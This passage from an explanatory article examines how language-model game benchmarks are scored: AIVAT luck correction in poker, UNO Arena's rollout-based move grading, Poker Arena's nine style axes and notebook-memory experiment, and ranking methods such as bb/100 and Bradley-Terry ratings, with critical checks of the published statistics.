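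A poor value function makes the scores less precise but doesn't change their average. If it gave zero for everything, the scores would be +50 after a bet and −50 after a check, with a standard deviation of 43. If it had the values backwards, with the program at −100 after a bet and +100 after a check, the scores would be +100 and −200. They would still average +25, but their standard deviation would be 130, which is less precise than counting chips.

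### How many hands the method saves

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em between two copies of a program, with the same blinds and stacks as Game Arena.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| Card corrections only (MIVAT) | 21.3 | 67% |
| Card corrections and averaging over hands | 16.1 | 38% |
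| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation about threefold, so it needed about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Each model played 180,000 hands in Game Arena. Over that many hands, the standard deviation in the first row gives an interval of about ±6 bb/100, and the one in the last row gives about ±2 bb/100.

Burch and colleagues got this gain with a crude value function, taken from a much-simplified version of the game, that couldn't distinguish most sets of cards. Leduc Hold'em is small enough to solve, so there they had almost perfect values for a program playing itself, and AIVAT removed 99.8 percent of the standard deviation. When they kept those values but replaced the opponent with one that called or raised at random, the reduction fell to between 48 and 75 percent. The 75 percent reduction came from correcting only the program's choices. Correcting the random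 player's choices as well made the scores slightly noisier, presumably because the values were calculated for good play.

Better value estimates have since increased the savings. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analysed 71,439 hands that 15 language-model set-ups had played against GTO Wizard, a near-perfect poker program. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 (range 24 to 86). The GTO Wizard team promises only a tenfold saving, and Li and colleagues put it at about thirtyfold in their PokerSkill paper. The factor of 54 is the best supported of the three figures because it comes from comparing the raw and corrected results of every hand, but it applies only to this opponent and its value function.

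Li and colleagues paid $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, and at those prices these factors determine what researchers can afford. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of testing 14 language models over 5,000 hands each. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and ran for 636 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $323, and the small GPT-5.4 Nano cost $3.27. All 14 together cost about $5,200. If the true saving is thirtyfold, getting the same precision from raw chip counts would have cost about $57,000 for GPT-5.4 and about $156,000 for all 14.

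### When the value function has seen the results

Kim and Sandholm show how the method can go wrong. They took the public records of 10,000 hands that Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em, played against professionals. They used an optimiser to set the value of every situation in those hands, without restriction, so that the corrected scores would vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a game where one player's winnings are another's losses. In a second experiment they optimised the result of the statistical test instead, and could produce overwhelming evidence from the same hands that each player was winning or that the player was losing.

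The proof that the score is unbiased holds only if the organiser fixes the value function before the card is dealt, because otherwise the corrections may not average zero. Someone who already knows which cards were dealt can assign them low values, making every correction positive. Kim and Sandholm therefore want organisers to fix the value function before they see the data. They know of no published result that breaks this rule, and they accept the original Pluribus findings.

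Li, Chen and Huang relax the rule a little by letting the value function learn from earlier hands during a match, as long as no hand influences its own correction. In two Leduc tests where the starting values didn't fit the opponent, learning during the match closed 77 to 79 percent of the gap in variance between frozen values and perfect ones.

Their paper also examines the practice of repeatedly checking the result and stopping as soon as it looks significant, which is more tempting when evaluation is cheaper. They simulated 2,000 matches in which the true difference was zero and checked an ordinary 95 percent interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. The interval excluded zero at some point in 61 percent of the matches. Organisers who want to stop early need a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed to hold at every check. The practical version still gave false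 alarms in 10.4 percent of the simulated matches, about twice the intended rate. A stricter version gave none, but its width depends mostly on the largest possible result of a single hand, so AIVAT typically cut the number of hands needed by only about 27 percent.

### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Because some value estimates are more reliable than others, Kim and Sandholm calculated how uncertain each hand's corrected score was and gave uncertain hands less weight in the average. To avoid the problem they had just demonstrated, they split the Pluribus hands into ten parts and corrected each part with a value function trained on the other nine. They didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. The last row gives the result published earlier by Pluribus's creators, who did have the probabilities.

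| Method | Pluribus's result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| Card corrections, older value function | −9.8 | 8.5 |
| Card corrections, new value function | −2.5 | 9.9 |
| The same, with less weight on uncertain hands | −2.2 | 7.5 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's action probabilities | +4.8 | 2.5 |

The new value function learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, and with equal weights it did worse than counting chips. The new weights lowered its standard error by 24.5 percent, so it needs 43 percent fewer hands for the same precision, but only about 27 percent fewer than counting chips does. The weights can also bias the result if the uncertain hands tend to be the ones a player wins or loses heavily. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias here at 0.3 bb/100, far less than the gain in precision.

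The action probabilities made much more difference than the weights. With the probabilities, the standard error was less than a third of the raw one, and a player that had lost chips overall came out as a probable winner.

### Why two language models are a poor fit

To use AIVAT in full, an organiser must know how likely a player was to take each action with each hand it could have held. The organiser of an arena of commercial language models usually sees only the chosen action, so it has to estimate these probabilities by giving the model the same decision many times. On the river, the model could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, given the shared cards and the opponent's hand. Asking 50 times about each pair would take almost 50,000 replies for one decision, and playing more hands would be far cheaper.

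When neither player's probabilities are available, only the card corrections can be used. In Burch and colleagues' test, these cut the number of hands needed by a third. They would probably save less when combined with the mirrored deals that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used, because mirrored deals already remove some of the same luck.

A known reference opponent makes it possible to correct for one of the two players. GTO Wizard calculates its own action probabilities, so the benchmark can correct for its choices and average over the hands it could have held. The language model's choices stay uncorrected, but this may matter little, because Provost and colleagues found that the models vary their play much less than GTO Wizard does. A model that always plays a hand the same way adds no luck through its choices. Arenas in which the models write poker bots could also use the full method,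 since the organisers can run a bot's code on any hand with very little computation.

But GTO Wizard is a commercial product, and outsiders can't inspect its value function, so they have to trust that the company finalized it before the matches. Li, Chen and Huang recommend publishing the corrected result of every hand, along with the stopping rule. Other researchers could then repeat the final calculation, though they still couldn't tell whether someone had tampered with the corrections.

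The method also applies to games other than poker, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out. In UNO, the harness has a record of which cards are left in the draw pile, so it could correct for the luck of every draw without any information about how the models choose. It would still need a good estimate of how much each card helps the player who draws it.

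## Scoring each decision: UNO Arena and Poker Arena

Even when corrected for luck, a match result doesn't show which choices were good. UNO Arena and Poker Arena are attempts to score the choices themselves. UNO Arena compares each move with the other moves the player could have made. Poker Arena measures a model's habits over many hands, such as how it sizes its bets.

UNO Arena is the older of the two. In 2024 Qin and colleagues used it to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and small versions of Llama 2 and ChatGLM3. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the rankings are now only of historical interest, but organisers could still use the scoring method for any game with few options per turn.

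### How UNO Arena scores a move

On each turn, the model reads its own hand, a list of the playable cards, the last few moves, the size of the draw pile and the number of cards its opponent holds. It replies with its reasoning and the number of the card it has chosen. The software scores that choice in four steps:

1. It lists every legal move in the position.
2. It makes each move in a copy of the game and plays on to the end, with every player choosing at random. Such a simulated continuation is a rollout.
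3. It repeats this many times per move. The share of rollouts won by the player who made the move is the move's estimated win chance.
4. It ranks the moves by their estimates and labels the top one optimal.

In Ann and Ben's earlier hand, the face-up card is a red 3, Ann holds a red 9, a green 4 and a Wild, and Ben holds a red 6, a green 8 and a blue 4. If Ann plays the red 9, Ben has to play the red 6 and Ann has to play the Wild. In a rollout she then names a colour at random. She wins on her next turn if she names green or blue. After blue, Ben must play his blue 4, and her green 4 matches its number. So at least half of the rollouts that start with the red 9 end in a win for Ann. If she opens with the Wild, no colour gives her a certain win on her third turn. The red 9 should therefore score higher in the rollouts, and it is the winning move.

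Rollouts only estimate a move's chance of winning. Suppose one move wins 52 percent of random continuations and another wins 50 percent. With 100 rollouts per move, the software would rank them in the wrong order 39 percent of the time. With 10,000, it would almost never do so. Qin and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they used, only that they balanced precision against computing time.

Their safeguard is the "critical" decision. A decision is critical if the gap between its best and worst moves is at least a threshold *p*:

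highest estimated win chance − lowest estimated win chance ≥ *p*

Qin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15 for the matches against a random player, so that score covers only decisions where the choice changes the chance of winning by at least 15 percentage points. They used a threshold of zero for the five-model games, so that score covers every decision, including many where the options are nearly equal and their ranking is mostly rollout noise.

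### Hit rate and average rank

From the rankings they calculate two scores, separately for decisions with two, three and four options, since UNO seldom offers more. The first is the optimal decision hit rate, or ODHR@K, where K is the number of options:

ODHR@K = times the player chose the top-ranked move ÷ decisions with K options

The second is the average decision rank, or ADR@K, the mean rank of the chosen moves. The best move has rank 1, so lower is better. A player who chooses at random picks the best move 1/K of the time and has an average rank of (K + 1)/2.

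| Options | Hit rate by chance | Average rank by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 |

With two options, the average rank adds nothing to the hit rate. If a player picks the better move a fraction *h* of the time, it picks the worse one the rest of the time, so

ADR@2 = 1 × *h* + 2 × (1 − *h*) = 2 − *h*

Against the random player, GPT-4 chose the better of two moves 61.47 percent of the time, which gives 2 − 0.6147 = 1.385 and matches its published average rank. With three or four options, how often a player picks the best move no longer determines its average rank, because average rank also distinguishes a player who often picks the second-best move from one who often picks the worst.

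### Results against a random player

In the first experiment, each player played a random opponent on the same 500 shuffled decks. Besides the language models, Qin and colleagues entered a DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learns from its own games to estimate how good each move is.

| Player | Games won | Hit rate, 2 options | Hit rate, 3 options | Hit rate, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 61.5% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
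| DQN | 57.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 57.3% | 32.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini-Pro | 53.8% | 53.9% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama 2 | 53.6% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 27.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 48.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 25.4% |

The random player always moved first, so the baseline is again the 49 percent win rate that Romano Martinez and Roberts reported for the second seat. ChatGLM3 played no better than chance. The margin of error over 500 games is about 4.4 points, so Llama 2 and Gemini-Pro only just beat the baseline. GPT-4 beats it easily, but its 5.8-point lead over the DQN is slightly too small to rule out luck.

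GPT-4 also has the best hit rate at two and three options, but decision scores don't always match win rates. GPT-3.5 won more games than Gemini-Pro, even though it chose the best of three moves slightly less often than a random player would. Qin and colleagues don't say how many decisions lie behind each score, so readers can't calculate the margins of error.

UNO Arena supports its new scores by reporting that they correlate with the win rate. It gives correlations of 0.85 for the hit rate at three options and −0.86 for the average rank, and attributes both to the matches against the random player. But those matches give a correlation of only 0.71 for that hit rate. The published figures fit the results of the five-model games described next. With only five models, a correlation of 0.85 is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

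### Five models in one order

For the second experiment, Qin and colleagues put all five models at one table. The models always sat in the order shown here.

| Seat | Model | Games won | Hit rate, 2 options | Hit rate, 3 options | Hit rate, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 | 22.8% | 52.6% | 39.6% | 26.8% |
| 2 | GPT-4 | 24.2% | 54.8% | 41.4% | 29.0% |
| 3 | Gemini-Pro | 20.4% | 49.9% | 33.1% | 25.7% |
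| 4 | Llama 2 | 20.0% | 54.1% | 34.8% | 24.9% |
| 5 | ChatGLM3 | 15.6% | 50.5% | 33.1% | 25.0% |

Apart from GPT-4's, the win rates fall steadily from the first seat to the last. Seat order may explain part of this, but probably not all of it, because the five models finished in the same order against the random player, where all of them moved second. The seating may have inflated or hidden gaps between the models, but the ranking doesn't depend on it.

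The number of games is also in doubt. Qin and colleagues say they used 200 decks, but a win rate of 22.8 percent over 200 games would mean 45.6 wins. All five win rates are multiples of 0.2 percent, which fits 500 games with 114, 121, 102, 100 and 78 wins. The wins add up to 515, presumably because players tied when the draw pile ran out.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is 1.4 percentage points, or seven games out of 500. Luck could produce a gap of up to 6 points between two equal models in 500 games, and up to 9.5 points in 200. The gap between GPT-4 and ChatGLM3 is 8.6 points, which is more than luck would explain if they played 500 games but borderline if they played 200. Qin and colleagues name GPT-4 the best of the five, and their matches against the random player support that better than these games do.

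### Reflection with TuTri

Qin and colleagues also tried to make the models play better. Their TuTri player prompts a model three times for each decision. The first prompt is the ordinary one. The second adds statistics about the cards played so far, such as how many green ones have gone, and asks the model to reconsider. The third adds advice and asks again. The model is advised to play low numbers early and save Wilds, unless the opponent is about to win. When choosing a colour, it is advised to name the one it holds most of and avoid one the opponent seems to have. When deciding whether to challenge, it is reminded that a wrong challenge means drawing six cards.

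Each model then played 200 two-player games against its own TuTri version.

| Model | Ordinary version won | TuTri version won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 44.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 2 | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| ChatGLM3 | 47.0% | 54.0% |

The TuTri version of Gemini-Pro won 6.5 points more than an even share. Qin and colleagues describe this as a gain of 12.5 points, but that is the gap between the two sides' win rates, which counts the improvement twice because every win for one side is a loss for the other. With 200 games, luck can move a win rate by about 7 points either way, so none of the five results is convincing alone.

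Together, the five matches are slightly stronger evidence, since the TuTri version won more games in each. Over the 1,000 games, it won 536 and the ordinary version won 470, including a few shared wins. That is a gap of 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.2. Qin and colleagues don't say who moved first. If the TuTri player always did, roughly two points of the gap would come from moving first, and the rest could be luck. Reflection may well have helped, but it also took three replies per decision instead of one.

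All five models won more games with TuTri, but their decision scores were mixed. Four chose the best move more often when they had three options, while three did worse with four options.

Qin and colleagues then removed one reflection step at a time from the Gemini-Pro player. The full version won 56.5 percent of its games, compared with 52.5 percent without the game statistics and 53.5 percent without the advice. They concluded that the statistics matter more, but the two reduced versions differ by two games in 200, and luck alone could easily move any of these comparisons by nearly 10 points. The threshold is also mislabeled in one of the two TuTri tables. The full Gemini-Pro player has identical decision scores in both, but one lists the threshold as zero and the other as 0.15.

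### Whether the "best" move is a fair standard

In positions where two moves differed by at least 15 points, GPT-4 chose the worse one 39 percent of the time. The cause could be poor play or a fault in the standard used to judge the moves.

The rollouts may be flawed because they seem to start from the true state of the game. Qin and colleagues don't describe replacing the opponent's cards with guesses, so the label "optimal" seems to depend on cards the model can't see. This can mark the best choice given what the player knows as wrong. Suppose a player can play a blue card, a yellow card or a Skip, and the opponent is equally likely to be short of blue or yellow cards. Skip may be the best choice for a player who can't tell which, but the rollouts could rate the color the opponent is short of higher.

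| Move | Win chance if the opponent lacks blue | Win chance if the opponent lacks yellow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue card | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Yellow card | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Skip | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The Skip is the right move for anyone who can't see the opponent's hand, but software that can see it will always rank one of the coloured cards first. A player who correctly chose the Skip every time would have a hit rate of zero here and an average rank of 2, the same average rank as a random player. A player who always chose the blue card would have a hit rate of 50 percent.

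The obvious repair is to deal the opponent many possible hands, consistent with what the player has seen, and average the results. The Skip then comes first with 60 percent. Valet's search player guessed the unseen cards in a similar way. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes two known problems with such guessing:

- **Strategy fusion** means that a program makes different decisions in situations that the player can't tell apart. If the program solves each guessed deal with the cards face up, it assumes that the player will later know which deal is the real one, and it overrates moves that depend on this knowledge.
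- **Non-locality** means that the likely hidden cards depend on what happened earlier, as with the draws in Crazy Eights, so a program that ignores past moves will deal some impossible hands.

Rollouts with random moves mostly avoid strategy fusion, since a random player ignores everyone's cards. For programs that solve the guessed deals, *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reports better play when the program waits until later in the simulation to treat all cards as face up, especially in games where strategy fusion is severe. To counter non-locality, a program can favour hands that fit the opponent's earlier moves. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) found that this seems to help overall, though a clever opponent can exploit it by playing misleading cards.

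These problems may matter less than they sound. *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) cites an analysis concluding that face-up guessing loses little in games such as bridge and Skat. In those games, however, each card played reveals information and no new cards arrive, so uncertainty shrinks quickly. UNO players keep drawing hidden cards, so the result may not carry over.

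The other doubtful assumption is that everyone plays at random after the move. A Wild is valuable because a good player can hold it until it wins the game or prevents a loss, but a random player plays it as soon as chance picks it. Rollouts therefore tend to undervalue saving a Wild, which the TuTri advice recommends. A model that follows good advice could win more games and still have a lower hit rate. That might explain the mixed decision scores, though luck might too.

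Random rollouts can still be useful. In Entropic Thoughts' *Troubles In Solving Uno*, a hobby programmer describes trying to build an UNO solver for games with open cards. The simplest version chose moves by random rollouts, as UNO Arena's standard does. It beat the programmer's more elaborate search methods because it ran more rollouts while they spent time on bookkeeping. The solver never became a good guide to the game, however, because the better programs blocked each other so well that many games ended in a stalemate. Players can't block this way without seeing the opponent's hand.

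UNO Arena's organisers could easily check their standard for "optimal" moves. They could enter a player that simulates games using guesses of its opponents' hands, and measure how often it chooses the "optimal" move. If it did so only 65 percent of the time, GPT-4's 61.5 percent would look very good.

### Poker Arena's nine axes

Random rollouts would be a poor guide in poker, because a random player folds strong hands and calls with hopeless ones. *Poker Arena* (2026) therefore grades the style of play and the written reasoning. It seated seven models at one no-limit hold'em table for 1,000 hands, split into 50 sessions of 20, and logged 9,115 actions. Every player starts a session with 1,000 chips. The blinds begin at 5 and 10 chips and rise every five hands, reaching 50 and 100 for the last five hands. A player who still has 1,000 chips at that point holds only ten big blinds, so a single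 hand often decides the session.

The researchers calculate nine scores, or axes, each running from 0 to 1.

| Axis | What raises the score | Calculated from | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet sizing | A mix of bet sizes close to a poker solver's | Actions | DeepSeek V3.1, 0.79 |
| Bluffing | Bluffs that succeed, are deliberate and come at plausible moments | Actions and one AI judge | Grok 4, 0.83 |
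| Opponent reading | Different play against different opponents, with specific reasons | Actions and three AI judges | Grok 4, 0.46 |
| Composure | The same style before and after a big loss | Actions | GPT-5.4, 0.89 |
| Adaptability | Changes of style that go with better results | Actions | |
| Prediction | Correct statements about its own hand and chance of winning | Written reasoning | |
| Mixing | Varied actions in similar situations | Actions | |
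| Factual accuracy | Correct hand types, odds and cards | Written reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.74 |
| Position | Playing more hands in the later seats, as a solver does | Actions | GPT-5.4, 0.83 |

The bet-sizing axis shows how such a score works. For each kind of bet, the software sorts the model's bets into seven sizes relative to the pot and compares their shares with a solver's:

*S* = 1 − ½ × Σ |model's share − solver's share|

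When the solver raises before the flop and bets again on the flop, it bets 25 to 40 percent of the pot 45 percent of the time, 40 to 60 percent of the pot 30 percent of the time, and other sizes the rest of the time. A model with the same mix scores 1. A model that always bets half the pot scores 0.30, the share of its bets that overlap with the solver's. (The researchers' guide gives this model about 0.55, which doesn't match their formula.) The axis doesn't account for the model's cards, so a model could match the solver's bet sizes with the wrong hands and still score well.

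### Chips against the average score

The average of the nine axes ranks the models differently from the chips.

| Model | Chips won or lost | Sessions won | Rank by average axis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | 7 | 3 |
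| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | 3 | 7 |

The researchers read this as proof that a single ranking hides how a model plays. They say Claude won because it had no serious weakness, and conclude that consistency across skills beats excellence in one. The evidence for that is thin, because three of the seven models had more even scores than Claude, and the researchers elsewhere attribute Claude's chip lead to the high variance of poker.

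Luck is a plausible explanation for these results, because 1,000 hands is a small sample for poker. Only two of Poker Arena's 95% intervals exclude zero: Claude's, from +6,720 to +26,351 chips, and Kimi's, from −18,206 to −6,693. Claude's median session gained just 75 chips, and seven sessions account for 12,058 of its net gain of 15,730. In the best of those sessions, Claude reraised before the flop with an ace and a queen, and GPT-5.4 went all-in. Claude had estimated about a 40 percent chance against the strongest hands it feared, and it won the pot. Compared session by session, Claude's total lead over Grok is about 12,000 chips, with a margin of error about as large.

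The average axis scores are no more certain. Grok scores 0.614 (interval 0.528 to 0.701) and Claude 0.575 (0.485 to 0.663). All seven models' intervals overlap, so the fifth-place ranking could easily change in a second tournament. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings, though the ranks in the table give 0.50. With seven models, neither value differs significantly from zero.

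The models also competed with unequal reasoning settings. Claude had up to 4,096 tokens for extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen had no extended reasoning.

### What the axes measure

Averaging the axes with equal weights implies that they are equally important and separate. A model that correctly names its own hand gets credit for both prediction and factual accuracy, so this skill has more influence than one that counts once. Composure and adaptability barely distinguish the models, whose scores differ by at most 0.024 on each. The ranking by average therefore depends on the other axes, several of which have problems.

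Bluffing is the clearest case. The formula is

0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × board + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak calls ÷ bluffs)

Here success is the share of bluffs after which everyone folded, intent is the share that the judge considered deliberate, and board is the share made when the shared cards suited a bluff. The last term compares how often the model calls with a weak hand to how often it bluffs. Grok's leading score of 0.83 comes from six bluffs, four of them successful, but the researchers require 20 for full confidence. Because the last term divides by the bluffing rate, bluffing twice as often with the same success rate would have lowered Grok's score by 0.07. Much of the score also depends on whether opponents fold.

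A bluff's success rate is a poor measure of the decision behind it, as one of Grok's bluffs shows. Grok held an ace and an eight, neither of which paired with a shared card, and bet twice until DeepSeek folded a king and a jack. Grok already had the better hand, because ace-high beats king-high. With one card to come, it would have won about six times out of seven if DeepSeek had stayed in.

A similar difficulty affects factual accuracy. The software treats any card a model mentions as invented if it is neither in the model's hand nor on the table. A model therefore loses points for wondering whether its opponent holds the ace of hearts, although this is ordinary poker reasoning that the opponent-reading axis is meant to encourage. The researchers illustrate the factual-accuracy axis with a hand in which Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, and the table showed the 4, 2 and 6 of hearts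 and the 9 of diamonds. Kimi wrote that it had a queen-high flush and feared only the ace or king of hearts. The researchers call this a hallucination and say Kimi was one heart short. But the two hearts in its hand and the three on the table made a flush, and Kimi was right to fear a higher one.

A quarter of the score on the same axis depends on whether the model states the pot odds correctly, but the harness prints the pot odds in the prompt, so a model can earn that part by copying them.

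The published numbers for the position axis are inconsistent. Half of the score measures whether a model plays more hands from later seats, and the other half measures how close its rates are to a solver's. Kimi's published rates rise with every seat, from 38 to 78 percent, so the first half alone should give it 0.5. Its published score is 0.26, and the researchers name this as one of the two main causes of its losses. The rates also conflict with the rest of the paper, which reports that Gemini played 14.8 percent of its hands overall, even though its rate from every seat is at least 26 percent.

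Two more axes can penalise good play or credit bad play. Composure falls when a model changes its style after a big loss, but a player who has lost half its chips while the blinds are rising should change its style. The software also counts some lost pots of just over 30 chips as big losses, though that is three big blinds at the start of a session and less than one at the end. Mixing is the share of actions other than the most common one, for each seat and betting round. It ignores the cards, so folding bad hands and raising good ones counts as mixing, and a player choosing at random would get close to the top score.

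The AI judges are a smaller worry, since they affect only two axes, bluffing and opponent reading. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, so the researchers say they took the bluffing judge from a family with no model in the tournament. But they name GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 was playing. For opponent reading, they wanted three judges from three families, none of them the contestant's. The judges came from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, so only two are eligible when the contestant belongs to one of those families.

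An arena could still score habits. A solver could calculate how many chips each bet gave up, given the cards, which would measure poker skill more directly than the nine axes do.

### The memory experiment

*Poker Arena* also tests whether models learn from earlier games. Each model has a notebook of up to 16,000 characters. After every hand it reads a summary and decides whether to rewrite its notes, with instructions to record opponents' habits rather than individual hands. Opponents keep the same anonymous labels in every session, so old notes stay usable.

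Claude, GPT and Kimi each played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament and ten with an empty notebook, using the same deck seeds. The table gives the average chips won per session in the two conditions, which the researchers call A and B. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the notes had no effect.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | A minus B | *p*-value |
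|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.09 |

None of the differences reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers conclude that notes help GPT, hurt Kimi and leave Claude roughly unchanged. But Claude's difference has the smallest *p*-value of the three, so the evidence for an effect is, if anything, slightly stronger for Claude than for GPT.

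It isn't clear which condition had the notes. It was condition A according to the main text, but condition B according to the table of results for each session, the chart and the description of the software. If it was B, notes hurt GPT and helped Kimi, and the researchers' explanation, that GPT uses old notes sensibly while Kimi relies on them too heavily, has the two models reversed.

The experiment may also have used too few shuffles. The researchers took the deck seeds from a single session of the main tournament, so the ten sessions may have repeated a small set of deals. This might explain why Claude lost between 35 and 80 chips in all ten sessions of condition A, since it may have kept getting the same poor cards and folding them. If the deals did repeat, the experiment can't show whether notes help with other cards.

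It is also unclear whether notes carried over between sessions in the main tournament. The paper says every session began with an empty notebook, but it attributes Claude's biggest win to notes built up over earlier sessions. If notes did carry over, the 50 sessions weren't independent, and the chip intervals are probably too narrow.

If the true differences are as large as those in the table, a clearer experiment would need only 20 to 30 sessions per condition for each model, each with a fresh shuffle, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

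## Ranking models from their matches against each other

Grades for single moves help explain a result, but for a leaderboard, organisers use the matches to calculate one score per model. They can do this in several ways, which don't always rank the models in the same order. With every method, the results also depend to some extent on which models took part.

### Win rate, chips and ratings

The simplest score is the win rate, which doesn't reflect the margin of victory. It also doesn't adjust for the strength of the opponent, so it is fair only if all the models face the same opponents equally often.

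Poker organisers can instead use bb/100, the average number of big blinds a model wins per 100 hands, which takes into account the size of its wins and losses. This is closer to the aim of the game, because a good player tries to lose small pots and win large ones. But a model can build a high score by taking a lot of chips from one bad player.

A third method allows for the strength of the opponents. In the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a rating *R*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

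P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula. In Game Arena's chess, o3 has a rating of 1009 and GPT-5.2 has 933, a difference of 76 points. The predicted score for o3, with a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−76 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ 1.646 ≈ 0.61

A computer fits the ratings by searching for the set that makes the actual results most likely. With those ratings, the formula predicts the same number of wins for each model as that model really had. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the organisers can add any constant to all of them. The weakest chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, is set at zero, so o3's rating of 1009 means it is 1009 points above DeepSeek V3.2. That rating would change if a weaker model took the bottom place.

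Ratings can also predict matches that nobody played. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat B 64 percent of the time and C 76 percent of the time, even if A and C never met. This helps when companies withdraw old models before new ones arrive, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list as an open problem for their arena. But these predictions rely on the strong assumption that one number captures a model's strength. The formula can't represent a model that does well against cautious opponents and badly against aggressive ones, and it ignores the size of a win.

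### Game Arena's ten poker players

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rank their poker models by big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). The last column shows how often a model chose to put chips into the pot beyond its required blind.

| Model | bb/100 | 95% interval | Share of hands played |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 96% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 92% |
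| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 90% |

GPT-5.2 is clearly first, and it was the only model to win more than half of its matches against every opponent, with win rates from 57 to 76 percent. The order behind it is less certain because Grok 4's interval overlaps those of o3 and both Claude models. The models with the best and worst results both played at least nine hands in ten, so playing many hands doesn't explain the ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from decisions after the flop.

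Kaggle has since added newer models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded on 31 March that Claude Opus 4.6 had entered the poker leaderboard in second place with 31.88 bb/100. This is slightly higher than o3's 29.7 in the table, but the two scores come from different pools of opponents, so the difference may not mean that Opus 4.6 plays better.

### What one weak model does to everyone's score

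Every chip one model wins is lost by another, so the scores add up to zero when all the models play the same number of hands. The six winners in the table total +139.3 bb/100 and the four losers −139.3. GPT-5 mini alone lost 94.9 bb/100, or 68 percent of the losers' total.

Each score is an average over nine pairings. The nine other models won an average of 94.9 bb/100 from GPT-5 mini, and a ninth of that, about 10.5 bb/100, went into the average opponent's score. To remove GPT-5 mini from a model's result, we take out that pairing and average the other eight:

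new score = (9 × old score − winnings from GPT-5 mini) ÷ 8

The next table applies this to every model, under the simplifying assumption that all nine opponents won the same amount from GPT-5 mini. The last column instead adds a second copy of GPT-5 mini to the pool, assuming the two copies break even against each other.

| Model | Published score | Without GPT-5 mini | With a second GPT-5 mini |
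|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | +40.5 | +51.4 |
| o3 | +29.7 | +21.5 | +36.2 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | +18.6 | +33.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | +8.0 | +25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | +2.6 | +21.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | −5.7 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −23.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −28.9 | −4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −33.4 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | | −85.4 |

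Removing GPT-5 mini turns Gemini 3 Flash's small profit into a loss, and adding a second GPT-5 mini takes DeepSeek from a clear loss to breaking even, although neither Gemini nor DeepSeek plays any differently.

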